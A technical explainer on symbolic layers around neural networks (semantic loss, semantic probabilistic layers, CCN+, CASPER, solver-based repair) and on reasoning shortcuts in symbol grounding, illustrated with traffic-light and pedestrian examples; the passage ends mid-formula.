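# Symbolic filters, constraints and explanation layers around neural networks: what they control and what they explain

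## Where symbolic layers sit and what they are meant to improve

A symbolic layer is a module of explicit rules, logic or structured knowledge that acts on the inputs, outputs or explanations of a neural network. Engineers add one when a network performs well on average but must also stay within limits that can be written down, or when people need reasons they can check. Symbolic layers are part of neurosymbolic AI, which combines learning from data with reasoning over symbols.

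A neural network consists of layers of simple units with weighted connections between them. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down how the network should tell a pedestrian from a lamp post, and the method is hard to read off the weights afterwards. A logical rule is a statement that a person writes and a program can check, such as "if there is a red light or a pedestrian ahead, the car stops". This example has three variables (red light, pedestrian and stop), each true or false. Five of the eight possible combinations make the rule true, and these are called satisfying assignments. In the other three, the car drives on despite a red light, a pedestrian or both.

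A specification is the whole written set of rules, which can cover more than safety. In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) also include performance requirements, such as reaching a desired state within a given time, and they accept a set of tests as a specification for a computer program. Concepts are named quantities, like "pedestrian", that the network predicts and the rules use. A concept's grounding is the link between its name and what the network has learned to detect under that name.

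### Four positions around the network

Suppose a car's network takes camera images and produces three probabilities, for a red light, a pedestrian and the decision to stop.

A symbolic layer placed before the network works on the input images. It might reject a frame that is too dark, or add the distance to the next crossing from a map. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, describe this as using knowledge to make inputs more meaningful or better structured for the learning model. The layer controls what the network receives but not how the network uses it, so a clear image can still lead to a wrong decision.

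Rules can also enter during training, through the loss, the number that training tries to make small. Oneto, Navarin and colleagues, in *Neuro Symbolic AI and Complex Data*, give the general form:

L_task(θ) + λ · Σ φ_k(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, L_task for its error on the examples, and φ_k for the degree to which its outputs violate rule k. The number λ sets how much the rules count relative to the examples. One common choice of φ, the semantic loss, is the negative logarithm of the total probability that the network gives to assignments that satisfy the rule. Suppose the network outputs 0.9 for a red light, 0.1 for a pedestrian and 0.8 for stopping, and treat the three as independent. The probability of a red light, a pedestrian or both is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91. The probability that there is a reason to stop but the car drives on is 0.91 × 0.2 = 0.182, so the penalty is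 −ln 0.818, about 0.20. Raising "stop" to 0.95 cuts the penalty to about 0.05. Lowering "red light" to 0.1 instead cuts it further, to about 0.04. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by making the network miss the light, unless labelled examples counteract this.

Rules of this kind are soft constraints, which shape the weights during training but are not enforced afterwards. Belle, Benedikt and colleagues point out in *Logic and Neural Networks*, the record of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, that training minimises a loss that mixes data and constraints, which does not guarantee that the constraints are met.

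A layer after the network acts on its outputs. Beaudouin and colleagues describe an output filter built from rules supplied by subject experts. The filter can let an output through, block it or repair it, and it can enforce a hard constraint because every output must pass through it. When the outputs are an agent's actions, the filter is usually called a shield. A repair can satisfy a rule without producing the intended behaviour. Suppose a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, and the network gives 0.6 for a pedestrian, 0.1 for stopping and almost nothing for a red light. Rounding these values gives a pedestrian and no stop, which breaks the rule. The filter could fix this with a single change, either by stopping the car or by deleting the pedestrian. If it chooses the combination that the network's probabilities favour most, it deletes the pedestrian, because that combination scores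 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and stopping scores 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The repaired output obeys the rule, but the car drives on. A designer can prevent this by allowing repairs only to the action, a restriction that the rule itself does not contain.

An explanation layer sits beside the network and produces reasons for its decisions, such as "stopped because of a pedestrian". It doesn't change the decision, but it can influence the driver who might take over, the engineer looking for a fault, or the investigator after a crash. Many such layers work after the fact, by altering the input many times and fitting a simple model to the network's responses. Beaudouin and colleagues call the result an educated guess, with no guarantee of matching what happened inside the network. If the decision does pass through explicit rules, a trace of those rules is more reliable, but it covers only the steps after the network's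 output. It can show that "pedestrian" triggered "stop" without showing that the network had produced "pedestrian" in response to a shadow.

Real products often combine these positions without describing them in these terms. Chiatti and colleagues observe that mature industrial software surrounds its learned components with procedural "glue code" that encodes domain knowledge and imposes strict controls. A pre-processing script or post-processing heuristic is in effect a symbolic layer.

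### Four questions that need separate answers

A symbolic layer may be meant to make a system's outputs obey rules, make them correct, let people steer the system through the rules, or give reasons that are faithful to what produced the decision or useful to whoever receives them. Arguments for symbolic layers often shift from one of these goals to another, and published comparisons do not always help to separate them. Oneto and colleagues note that some methods improve accuracy, others interpretability and others mainly constraint satisfaction, and they ask for benchmarks that measure all three together.

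A car that never moves has a violation rate of zero under the stopping rule, but it is useless. An ambulance on an emergency call may have to cross a red light, so a filter that enforces the ordinary rule would make its behaviour worse. The fault here is in the specification, and better enforcement would only produce the wrong behaviour more consistently.

Steering a system by changing its rules can fail even when the system appears to follow those rules and predict accurately. For example, a network may have learned to classify pedestrians as red lights. This is a reasoning shortcut, and it is harmless as long as both mean "stop". But if an engineer changes the rules to let ambulances run red lights, the change also lets them drive on when a pedestrian is in the road.

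AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, does well on three of the questions and badly on the fourth. It writes its proofs in Lean, a language whose checker verifies every step, so an accepted proof is correct. Users can guide it by supplying lemmas, the intermediate results on which a proof builds, and can inspect the finished proof. They cannot inspect the search that found it, and Chiatti and colleagues point out that AlphaProof cannot explain why it proposes a particular lemma.

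An explanation can also be faithful without being useful to the person who receives it. Beaudouin and colleagues describe a semi-autonomous car that fails to slow for a cyclist. An engineer needs a detailed record of the decision process, while the driver needs to know quickly that the car has not recognised the cyclist and that she must intervene. Both accounts can be true, but each would be nearly useless to the other person.

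### From expert systems to hybrids

Interest in programs that give reasons predates current neural networks. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system that advised doctors on infections by applying hand-written if–then rules. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that both experts and non-experts would more readily accept such a program if it could explain its actions. MYCIN could cite the rules behind a conclusion, and almost all commercial expert-system software later adopted this type of explanation.

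MYCIN cited its rules accurately, but the citations were often not enough. Its rule about the antibiotic tetracycline, for example, was hard to understand because it left out the medical reason behind it. When William Clancey reused the explanations in a program for teaching students, they accomplished surprisingly little. He had once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but later thought a better label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know." Even without a neural network, a system made entirely of rules could give faithful reasons that people struggled to use.

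Beaudouin and colleagues describe several later hybrids with neural networks. A 1994 method trained a small network with an objective borrowed from rule bases (correctness, consistency and completeness). A 2003 design built expert rules into a network's structure, refined the rules by training the network on data, and then extracted the revised rules.

In a talk in 2020 the computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted such combinations into six types, and most surveys still start from his list. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises it as a scale of increasingly mature integration:

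- Type 1 is an ordinary neural network whose inputs and outputs happen to be symbols, such as words.
- Type 2 is a symbolic problem solver that calls a network for guidance. AlphaGo, which searched the tree of possible Go moves with a network's help, is the standard example.
- Type 3 puts a network and a symbolic reasoner side by side, as in systems that answer questions about images.
- Type 4 trains a network under a regime based on symbolic rules.
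- Type 5 turns rules into part of the network's loss.
- Type 6 is full integration, an ideal that Kautz said no existing system had reached.

According to *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (2022), Kautz first presented types 4 and 5 under one heading, then later split them to separate knowledge compiled into the weights from knowledge compiled into the loss. Several rival taxonomies exist, and none is generally accepted.

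Kautz's list is poorly suited to questions of control. Types 4 and 5 correspond reasonably well to symbolic layers used in training, but an output filter fits only loosely under type 3, and a module that only supplies reasons has no obvious place. The list also ranks tightly integrated systems higher, though a simple filter on the output can give a firmer guarantee than a sophisticated loss function.

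### The case for symbolic layers, and the doubts

Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), a working group at an October 2026 workshop of the French research agency CNRS, make the case for symbolic layers in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*. They base much of it on the difference between encouraging compliance and enforcing it. Rewards and penalties in training allow trade-offs, while an explicit layer in operation can check, restrict, repair or reject each output against a formal specification. They add that when a system's decisions pass through named concepts, people can trace a prediction, correct a mistaken concept and perhaps retrain the model so that the error does not recur.

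A guarantee covers what the user wanted only if the specification captures it and the network's symbols have their intended meaning. Interpretability also depends on the symbols having that meaning, and on the symbolic reasoning being simple enough to follow. A shield's guarantee further depends on assumptions about perception and the environment. A rule that the car always stops for a pedestrian therefore guarantees only that it always stops when the network reports one.

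Belle and Marcus make a larger claim in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, arguing against the view that scaling up networks is all that AI needs. The November 2025 Scientific American article *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes some experimental support from Jiayuan Mao, who uses a network to recognise objects and a symbolic program to reason about how they relate. By her account, a pure network needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy on the task, while her hybrid needs a tenth of that and still reaches 92% with a hundredth. These figures measure how efficiently the hybrid learns and have no bearing on whether anyone can control it.

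The same article quotes Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, who argues that general methods fed with data and computing power have repeatedly beaten systems built on human insight, and that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". It also quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning. Marra and colleagues answer one possible form of this objection, that training by gradients (small corrections computed backwards through the system) cannot pass through logic. They say that only the network needs gradients, and that several methods obtain them without a differentiable symbolic part.

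Sutton objects to rules as a source of ability, so his objection applies less to an output filter, which does not try to make the network more capable. Even if a network drove better than any hand-written strategy, its makers might still want a fixed rule that stops the car for pedestrians. The objection applies more where rules shape what the network learns, or where they replace judgement that people have never managed to write down. In the same article, which Scientific American reprinted from Nature, the roboticist Leslie Kaelbling, who takes neither side, warns that symbolic knowledge loses accuracy in subjects where rules have many exceptions.

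Symbolic layers also raise more mundane doubts, which may matter more in practice. Somebody has to write the rules and keep them current, which Oneto and colleagues describe as labour-intensive. Exact reasoning over probabilities can become intractable as the number of symbols grows. Rules are also not always easy to read, and Beaudouin and colleagues warn that a decision tree with thousands of branches itself needs explaining. At the Dagstuhl seminar, researchers who work on constraints said that one of their main challenges was demonstrating measurable improvement in real-world settings.

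### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof can establish that every output obeys the specification, even for untested inputs, which no experiment can do. But the proof depends on its assumptions, and it cannot show that the specification was the right one or that the symbol "pedestrian" corresponds to actual pedestrians. When a full proof is not feasible, Marra and colleagues suggest weaker substitutes, such as probability bounds or guarantees limited to single components or stated operating conditions.

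Benchmark experiments measure how often outputs are correct and how often they break a rule. They can also show how much accuracy is lost by enforcing the rules, which a proof of compliance does not show. They measure rare events poorly. If a car shows no violations in 10,000 independent test frames, the true violation rate could be as high as about 0.03%, at the 95% confidence level. At ten decisions a second, that would allow about eleven violations an hour, even if the road resembles the test set. Experiments can also test explanations, for example by changing a concept to see whether the decision changes as the explanation implies, or by counting how often extracted rules agree with the network they describe.

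It takes a study with people to find out whether they can steer a system or use the reasons it gives. Tests with a simulated user who always corrects the right concept show the most that correction could achieve. Real users may overlook the error, misread the concept's name, or trust a reason because it sounds sensible.

Field reports describe systems in operation, where rules become outdated and unexpected inputs arrive. They can show that an organisation can afford a layer and keeps it running. They seldom compare the same system with and without the layer, so it is hard to tell how much of the result the rules produced.

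## Proofs that a layer's outputs obey the rules

The methods below differ in what they prove about a layer's outputs, and one small example is enough to tell them apart. A network looks at a traffic light and outputs a probability of 0.6 that the red lamp is on and 0.7 that the green lamp is on. The rule forbids both at once. If the two probabilities are independent, there are four possible combinations:

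- red and green: 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42
- red only: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18
- green only: 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28
- neither: 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12

All but the first obey the rule, so the rule holds with probability 0.58. A program that reports every lamp with a probability above 0.5 would report red and green together, which breaks the rule.

### Semantic loss: a theorem about the penalty

Semantic loss turns the 0.58 into a penalty during training. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, define it for a rule α and a list of output probabilities p:

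L(α, p) ∝ −log Σ_{x obeys α} [ Π_{i on in x} p_i · Π_{i off in x} (1 − p_i) ]

The sum runs over every combination x that obeys the rule, and the product in brackets is the probability of that combination. For the two lamps, the loss is −ln 0.58, or about 0.54.

Xu and colleagues list properties that a sensible penalty should have. For example, a stricter rule should never give a smaller penalty than a looser one, and a rule that fixes a single label should give the same penalty as an ordinary training label. Their main theorem is that semantic loss is the only function, up to a constant factor, with all the listed properties. Semantic loss therefore gives the same penalty however a rule is written, unlike methods that translate logic into fuzzy arithmetic.

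The rule remains a soft constraint, which the network can still break. In one of the paper's experiments, a network had to mark the shortest path between two points on a 4 × 4 grid with some connections missing. Adding semantic loss raised the share of outputs that formed a valid path from 7.0% to 69.9%, but about three in ten still broke the rule. The share that matched the correct path rose from 5.6% to 28.5%.

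Like the stopping rule, the penalty favours some ways of obeying over others. For the two lamps it equals −ln(1 − r·g), where r and g are the probabilities of red and green. At r = 0.6 and g = 0.7, its slope is 0.7/0.58 ≈ 1.21 for red and 0.6/0.58 ≈ 1.03 for green. The penalty therefore pushes red down harder, because the network already gave green the higher probability.

*On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same traffic-light rule and proves that, when the network outputs independent probabilities, semantic loss reaches its minimum only if at least one lamp is certainly off. The network therefore cannot express "either red or green, equally likely, but never both" at that minimum, though this may be the right answer for a blurred image. More generally, the paper proves that independent probabilities minimise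 the loss exactly when some of them are fixed at 0 or 1 and those fixed values are enough to make the rule true. Training with this loss therefore encourages overconfidence. A network that gave a separate probability to every combination of labels would avoid the problem, but in its simplest form it would need 2^n outputs for n labels.

### Semantic probabilistic layers: no probability for illegal outputs

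Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, build the rule into the final layer of the network, so that it applies in use as well as in training:

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y q(y | x) · c(x, y)

Here x is the input and y is a complete output, such as "red on, green off". The probability the network would give y without the rule is q, and c is 1 if y obeys the rule and 0 otherwise. Dividing by Z makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1. In the example, Z is 0.58, and the layer assigns a probability of 0.31 to red alone, 0.48 to green alone, 0.21 to neither and exactly 0 to both.

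The layer guarantees that an illegal output has zero probability, for every input and any network weights, because it multiplies that output's probability by zero. It is also differentiable, so labelled examples can train the network through it. If the label is "red only", the training loss is −ln 0.31 ≈ 1.17, and reducing the loss raises the probability of "red only". The q in the formula need not treat the labels as independent, which avoids the limitation that van Krieken and colleagues describe.

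The guarantee applies to complete outputs, so a program that reads each label separately can still break the rules. After the layer, red has a probability of 0.31 and green 0.48. Both are below 0.5, so reading them separately gives "neither", the least likely of the legal answers. "Neither" still obeys the rule, but if a rule required exactly one of red, yellow and green, and each had a probability of one third, the same method would choose no colour and break the rule. Ahmed and colleagues avoid this by searching for the most probable complete output, which is "green only" in the first example.

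If the light is red, the output "green only" obeys the rules but is wrong. On the 4 × 4 grid task from the semantic-loss paper, every path the layer produced was valid, but only 37.6% matched the correct path.

### Why exact counting is expensive

Computing Z means adding up the probabilities of all legal combinations, a task known as weighted model counting. Two labels have four combinations, but 40 have about a trillion. In general the task is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Even deciding whether such a formula has a solution is NP-complete, and nobody knows an efficient method for either task that works on all formulas.

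The usual remedy is to compile the rule, once and in advance, into a circuit of additions and multiplications. For the two lamps the circuit can be:

r · (1 − g) + (1 − r) = 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.58

The circuit splits the legal outputs into those with red on and those with red off, and the two groups do not overlap. A more obvious translation of "red is off or green is off" would add 0.4 and 0.3 to get 0.7, which counts the case where both are off twice. Xu and colleagues explain that when the groups do not overlap and the factors in each product involve different variables, a computer can calculate the probability and its gradients in time proportional to the circuit's size.

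Ahmed and colleagues prove a similar result for their layer. If the circuit for the network's probabilities and the circuit for the rule divide up the variables in compatible ways, the time needed is at most proportional to the product of the circuits' sizes. But in the worst case, a compiled circuit is exponentially larger than the rule it came from. For paths across a 12 × 12 map, they give the size of the rule's circuit as 10^10.

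### CCN+: a fixed order of labels

Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues present *CCN+*, which does no counting, as a framework that makes any neural network comply with a set of requirements by design. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) describes its steps. The engineer chooses a fixed order for the labels. A compile phase then rewrites each rule as an implication whose conclusion comes later in the order than its conditions. If red comes before green, the rule against predicting both becomes "if red, then not green". In the apply phase, the layer goes through the labels in order and adjusts each prediction to fit the rules that have that label as their conclusion.

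The adjustment clamps each prediction into an allowed interval. If red comes first, green can be at most 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so it falls from 0.7 to 0.4 and the output is "red only". If green comes first, red falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the output is "green only". Both versions obey the rule for every input, but they give opposite answers for the same image.

The order is therefore a design decision that the rule does not specify. A car maker might put red first so that a contradictory reading makes the car stop. An engineer who kept the dataset's label order would also be making this decision, but without noticing.

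*PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) is a software package that builds such layers for PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. The engineer supplies the number of outputs and a text file with one requirement per line. A requirement can be a logical clause or a linear inequality, such as "the maximum temperature recorded is at least the minimum". The layer can be part of the network during training or correct the outputs of a finished network that the engineer cannot change. In both cases, the guarantee holds for every input.

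### Repair by a solver

Another option is to let the network produce whatever it likes and then have a solver, a general program for constrained problems, find the nearest legal output:

minimise ‖z − ŷ‖², subject to z obeying the rules

Here ŷ is the network's output and z is its replacement. For the two lamps, the rule can be written as the linear inequality r + g ≤ 1. The network's output adds up to 1.3, and the nearest point that satisfies the rule is 0.15 lower for each lamp, which leaves 0.45 for red and 0.55 for green. Only green is above 0.5, so the result is "green only". This happens because the network gave green the higher number, and the solver does not use the image.

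A solver's guarantee assumes that a legal output exists and that the solver has time to reach it. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, compare methods for inequalities that change with the input, and they class two iterative ones as satisfying the rules only asymptotically. Stopping such a method early can leave a small violation. CAffNet replaces the iteration with a formula. For rules of the form A(x)·y ≤ b(x), it takes each relevant subset of the inequalities, with matrix A_s and limits b_s, and computes a candidate output:

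f − A_s⁺(A_s·f − b_s) + (I − A_s⁺A_s)·w

In this formula f is the network's original output, A_s⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A_s (a generalised inverse) and I is the identity matrix. The first two terms move f to the nearest point on the boundary of the selected rules. The last term can then move that point along the boundary by an amount that depends on w, which a second network learns. For the lamps, training could move the repaired point from (0.45, 0.55) to (0.55, 0.45) and change the answer from green to red. If f is already legal, the layer returns it unchanged. Otherwise it discards every candidate that breaks a rule and returns the remaining one closest to f. Zhao and colleagues prove that the result satisfies all the inequalities for every input, provided that the legal region is never empty. The drawback is that the number of subsets can reach 2^m − 1 for m inequalities.

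The solver can also run before the system goes into use. *DeepSaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2023) trains a network to obey rules such as "if an object comes in front of a moving vehicle, the vehicle must stop". Ordinary gradient descent adjusts the early layers. For the last layer, the method searches for weights that make the rule hold for every input within a bounded range, using a solver when a quicker search fails. It calculates the lowest and highest values that could reach the last layer and requires the rule to hold everywhere between them. Because later changes to the early layers can break the guarantee, the method saves the best version of the network from just before those changes.

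The resulting network needs no filter when it runs. But the proof covers only inputs within a chosen range, which Goyal and colleagues suggest setting from the smallest and largest values in the training data.

### How CASPER works

Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2026), in *CASPER*, try to keep the hard guarantee without counting combinations or running a general solver. Their layer works on variables that take one of several values, such as the digit in a Sudoku cell. Suppose first that there is one variable and that the rules allow only some of its values. CASPER takes the allowed value t with the highest probability and raises it just above its competitors. Let A be the set of other values whose probability is at least ŷ_t − ε, where ε is a tiny margin. The new probabilities are:

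z_t = (ŷ_t + Σ_{j in A} ŷ_j + |A|·ε) / (1 + |A|)

z_j = z_t − ε for each j in A, and z_j = ŷ_j for all other values

In the paper's example, a network gives a shape a probability of 0.3 of being yellow and 0.5 and 0.2 of being two other colours, but the rule requires yellow. With ε = 0.01, the layer changes these probabilities to 0.405, 0.395 and 0.2, respectively. This output approximates the nearest point that satisfies the rule. Konathala and colleagues prove that the approximation always selects the same value as the exact calculation would.

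With many variables, CASPER handles them one at a time in a fixed order, so early choices could leave no legal value for a later variable. Suppose the variables are red, green and drive, in that order, with the rules "if red, do not drive" and "if green, drive". If both lamps are on, no value of "drive" is legal. To prevent this, CASPER compiles the rules before use. It works backwards through the order, removing one variable at a time and adding whatever rules the earlier variables need so that a legal value always remains. In this example, removing "drive" adds a rule that forbids red and green together.

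In the original two-lamp example, if CASPER processes red first, red stays on and green has to go off. Green's probabilities change from 0.7 for on and 0.3 for off to almost exactly 0.5 each, with off slightly ahead. If CASPER processes green first, green stays on and red goes off. The result therefore depends on the order in the same way as with CCN+. Each step finds the best legal value for one variable, but the steps together may not find the best complete output. Processing red first gives "red only", although "green only" is more probable.

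The correctness theorem covers any finite set of rules that can all hold together, with any input, network and order of the variables. In each case, the output obeys all the rules once ε is small enough. The proof goes through the variables one by one and relies on the compilation step, which ensures that any legal choice of values for the earlier variables can be extended to the next.

Most of the computation now happens during compilation. Konathala and colleagues prove that compilation can run in time proportional to at most (r + n)·k^(w+1), where r is the number of rules, n the number of variables and k the largest number of values that a variable can take. This bound grows exponentially with the conflict width w, which is the largest number of earlier variables tied to any one variable, including ties that the added rules create. Compilation must also determine whether all the rules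 can be satisfied at once. This problem is NP-complete, so no compilation method can be fast for every set of rules unless P = NP. CASPER avoids the counting problem, but it is practical only when the rules can be written with a small conflict width.

### Valid paths and good paths

CASPER's most striking results come from maps of the computer game Warcraft II. Given an image of a map, a network must mark the path from the top-left corner to the bottom-right with the lowest total weight, where each grass tile has a weight of 0.8 and each water tile 9.2. A path is valid if it is connected, stays on the grid and reaches the bottom-right corner, and optimal if no other path has a lower total weight. Konathala and colleagues trained on 10,000 maps, tested on 1,000, and averaged the results over five runs. They stopped any method that needed more than five seconds per training example.

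CTSketch and DeepSoftLog, two of the competitors, replace or shorten exact logical inference to save time, and give up the guarantee in this task.

| Method | Valid, 12 × 12 | Optimal, 12 × 12 | Valid, 30 × 30 | Optimal, 30 × 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 62.5% | 59.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| CTSketch | 62.8% | 60.4% | 6.1% | 5.1% |
| DeepSoftLog | 68.3% | 65.1% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| CCN+ | 100% | 74.2% | timed out | timed out |
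| CASPER in training only | 60.5% | 57.8% | 9.4% | 5.7% |
| CASPER in use only | 100% | 78.3% | 100% | 11.5% |
| CASPER in both | 100% | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% |

On the large maps, CASPER produced valid paths every time, while the approximate methods did so less than 7% of the time. But only 12.1% of CASPER's paths were optimal, and only 40.5% came within 10% of the lowest possible cost.

The network alone correctly predicted 97.5% of the individual parts of the path on the large maps. But a single gap makes a path invalid, and a long path has many places where a gap can occur. CASPER left the accuracy on individual parts almost unchanged, at 97.1%, and made the parts fit together.

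The last three rows of the table show that the gain comes from enforcing the rules when the network is used. Removing CASPER after training left the network performing about as poorly as one that had never had it, while adding CASPER to an already trained network achieved nearly the full effect. The network therefore seems to have learned little from the rules during training.

A layer also cannot supply information that the network lacks. In a related experiment on the large maps, Konathala and colleagues used the network's probabilities to run an exact search over all routes that move only down or right. The search found an optimal path 6.3% of the time. They conclude that the network finds roughly the right corridor but ranks neighbouring routes poorly, and that further progress requires a better network.

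Several details qualify the 100% result. CASPER enforces a rule about walks, which may visit the same tile twice, and a separate step then cuts out the loops. It uses this rule instead of the path rule because the walk version has a conflict width of 1 at every map size, while the path version's conflict width grows with the map. The researchers also worked out by hand which tiles a walk could occupy at each step, which cut compilation for the large maps from 32 hours to 16 minutes. They describe CASPER as needing no problem-specific engineering beyond the specification, but in this case the specification itself took a good deal of engineering.

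The comparison leaves out methods that predict the cost of each tile and pass these costs to a standard shortest-path algorithm, which always returns a valid path. Konathala and colleagues call these methods a strong alternative that solves a different formulation of the task. Someone who only needed a route would probably start with these methods.

They also report that the semantic probabilistic layer timed out even on the 12 × 12 maps. Ahmed and colleagues had earlier reported that all of its paths were valid at that size and that 78.2% matched the reference path exactly. CASPER matched 73.9% exactly. The two papers encoded the rule differently, so these percentages are not directly comparable, but the earlier result means that the time-out does not show that the older layer cannot handle maps of that size.

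The gap between valid and correct outputs is even wider in arithmetic. In one task, the network reads handwritten digits and predicts their sum, and the rule requires the digits and the sum to agree. With 16 digits, they agreed only 4.3% of the time without CASPER. With CASPER in both training and use, they always agreed, and the sum was correct in 85.8% of cases. With 1,024 digits, they still always agreed, but only 2.4% of the sums were correct. The network will almost certainly misread a few digits in a list that long, and checking the rule does not show which ones. Several of the approximate methods also obeyed the rule every time in this task, because they calculated the sum from their predicted digits.

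CASPER's formula saves training time on the same task. Konathala and colleagues built a second version that passes each repair to a general-purpose solver instead. With 256 digits, one round of training took 815 seconds with the solver and 62 with the formula, at similar accuracy. With 1,024 digits, the solver version timed out.

The Sudoku experiments used boards with handwritten clues. A board solver followed by CASPER completed 66.0% of the boards correctly, compared with 25.2% for CTSketch, the better of the two approximate methods. Compiling the rules for a whole board was intractable, so CASPER enforced "no repeated digit" separately on each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. This doesn't guarantee a valid board, because each cell belongs to three of these groups and a change that repairs a row can break a column. The full pipeline also included a network that blanked out doubtful cells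 and a conventional logic program that filled them in again. After those steps, CASPER's lead was smaller, at 84.7% against 81.0%.

### The specification has to be correct and complete

A specification can easily leave something out. Stoian and colleagues illustrate their file format with a network that has four outputs: traffic light, red, yellow and green. One line of the file requires a traffic light to have at least one colour, and the other three forbid each pair of colours on a traffic light. No line forbids the network from predicting a colour without a traffic light.

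Every rule in the file applies only if there is a traffic light, so the output "red, green, no traffic light" satisfies them all. A layer that processes the traffic light last can produce this output. With red at 0.6 and green at 0.7, such a layer leaves both colours unchanged and lowers the probability of a traffic light to at most 0.4, so the car no longer detects the traffic light. Adding a rule that a red, yellow or green lamp implies a traffic light prevents this.

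A specification can also be complete but wrong. The same file forbids red and yellow together, but traffic lights in Britain show that combination just before they turn green. If a network identified both lamps correctly, the layer would always change its answer to an incorrect one, because the layer is proven to enforce the rule.

Konathala and colleagues warn that errors which comply with the rules may go unnoticed, because every output looks valid. When the network reports red and green together, anyone can see that something is wrong, but a layer that changes this output to "green" removes the contradiction. An engineer can preserve this sign of error by recording how much probability the network gave to forbidden outputs before the layer acted (0.42 in this example).

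## Proofs that obeying the rules does not fix what the symbols mean

A record of forbidden outputs does not reveal reasoning shortcuts, such as reporting every pedestrian as a red light. The model grounds its symbols wrongly, but its final answers are still right and obey the rules.

In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) trace such errors to how people usually train these systems. Labelling every concept in every image is expensive, so the training data often contains only images and final answers, here "stop" or "go". The network must learn the concepts from those answers and the rule "stop if, and only if, there is a pedestrian or a red light". The rule treats the two concepts alike, so a network that mistakes a pedestrian for a red light still answers "stop" correctly and receives no penalty in training.

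The mistake affects explanations and any rule that treats pedestrians and red lights differently. If the driver asks why the car stopped, the explanation cites a red light on a road that has none. Even if the ambulance's emergency rule lets it cross red lights only when the road has no pedestrians, the ambulance is still dangerous, because the network reports "red light, no pedestrian". In both cases the reasoning applied to the network's output is valid. Formal verification can fail in the same way, because a proof that the car stops whenever the "pedestrian" output is on holds trivially for a network that never turns that output on.

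Marconato and colleagues consider shortcuts harmless when people want only accurate answers that obey the rules, and never reuse the concepts or read the explanations.

### Eight readings of four digits

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give an example small enough to work out by hand. A network has four outputs, n0 to n3, and each must stand for a different digit from 0 to 3. The rules say that n0 and n3 sum to 3, and so do n1 and n2. The engineer intends n0 to mean 0, n1 to mean 1, and so on, but eight readings obey the rules:

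| n0 | n1 | n2 | n3 | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | intended |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | shortcut |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | shortcut |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | shortcut |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | shortcut |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | shortcut |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | shortcut |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | shortcut |

Any of the four digits can go to n0, and that choice determines n3. The two remaining digits always sum to 3 and can go to n1 and n2 in either order, so there are 4 × 2 = 8 possible assignments.

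Suppose someone tells the system that n1 means 1. Then n2 must be 2, and 0 and 3 are left for n0 and n3 in either order, so two readings remain. Takemura and colleagues say in their introduction that four remain, but they count two in their appendix. Four would be correct if outputs could share a digit, because n0 could then take any value.

A label for n0 resolves the remaining ambiguity. Labels for n0 and n3 alone would not have been enough, since either one implies the other. In general, a label with r possible values can separate the readings into at most r groups, so distinguishing the correct reading from k shortcuts takes at least log_r(k + 1) labels, rounded up. Here log₄ 8 is 1.5, so at least two labels are needed. Labelling every output on which the valid readings disagree is always enough.

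Rules can sometimes determine the meanings without any labels. In another of the paper's examples, five outputs stand for the digits 0 to 4, with the rules n0 + n0 = 0, n0 + n1 = 1, n2 + n3 = 5 and n2 + n4 = 6. Only the intended assignment satisfies these rules if each digit occurs once, but if digits can repeat, (0, 1, 3, 2, 3) and (0, 1, 4, 1, 2) also satisfy them. An ordinary network can easily give two outputs the same meaning, so the engineer has to enforce the one-to-one condition rather than assume it.

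A quick check for shortcuts is to swap two digits throughout a valid reading. If the result is still valid, as when 1 and 2 change places in the four-digit example, the rules do not determine which of those digits is which. But a rule set can pass this check and still have shortcuts. Suppose three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the output before it, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two digits breaks a rule, but (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) are all valid.

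### Counting shortcuts before training

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, proved a formula that counts the possible shortcuts before anyone trains a network. With the correct grounding subtracted, it is:

number of shortcuts = Σ_{α in A} 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in S] − 1

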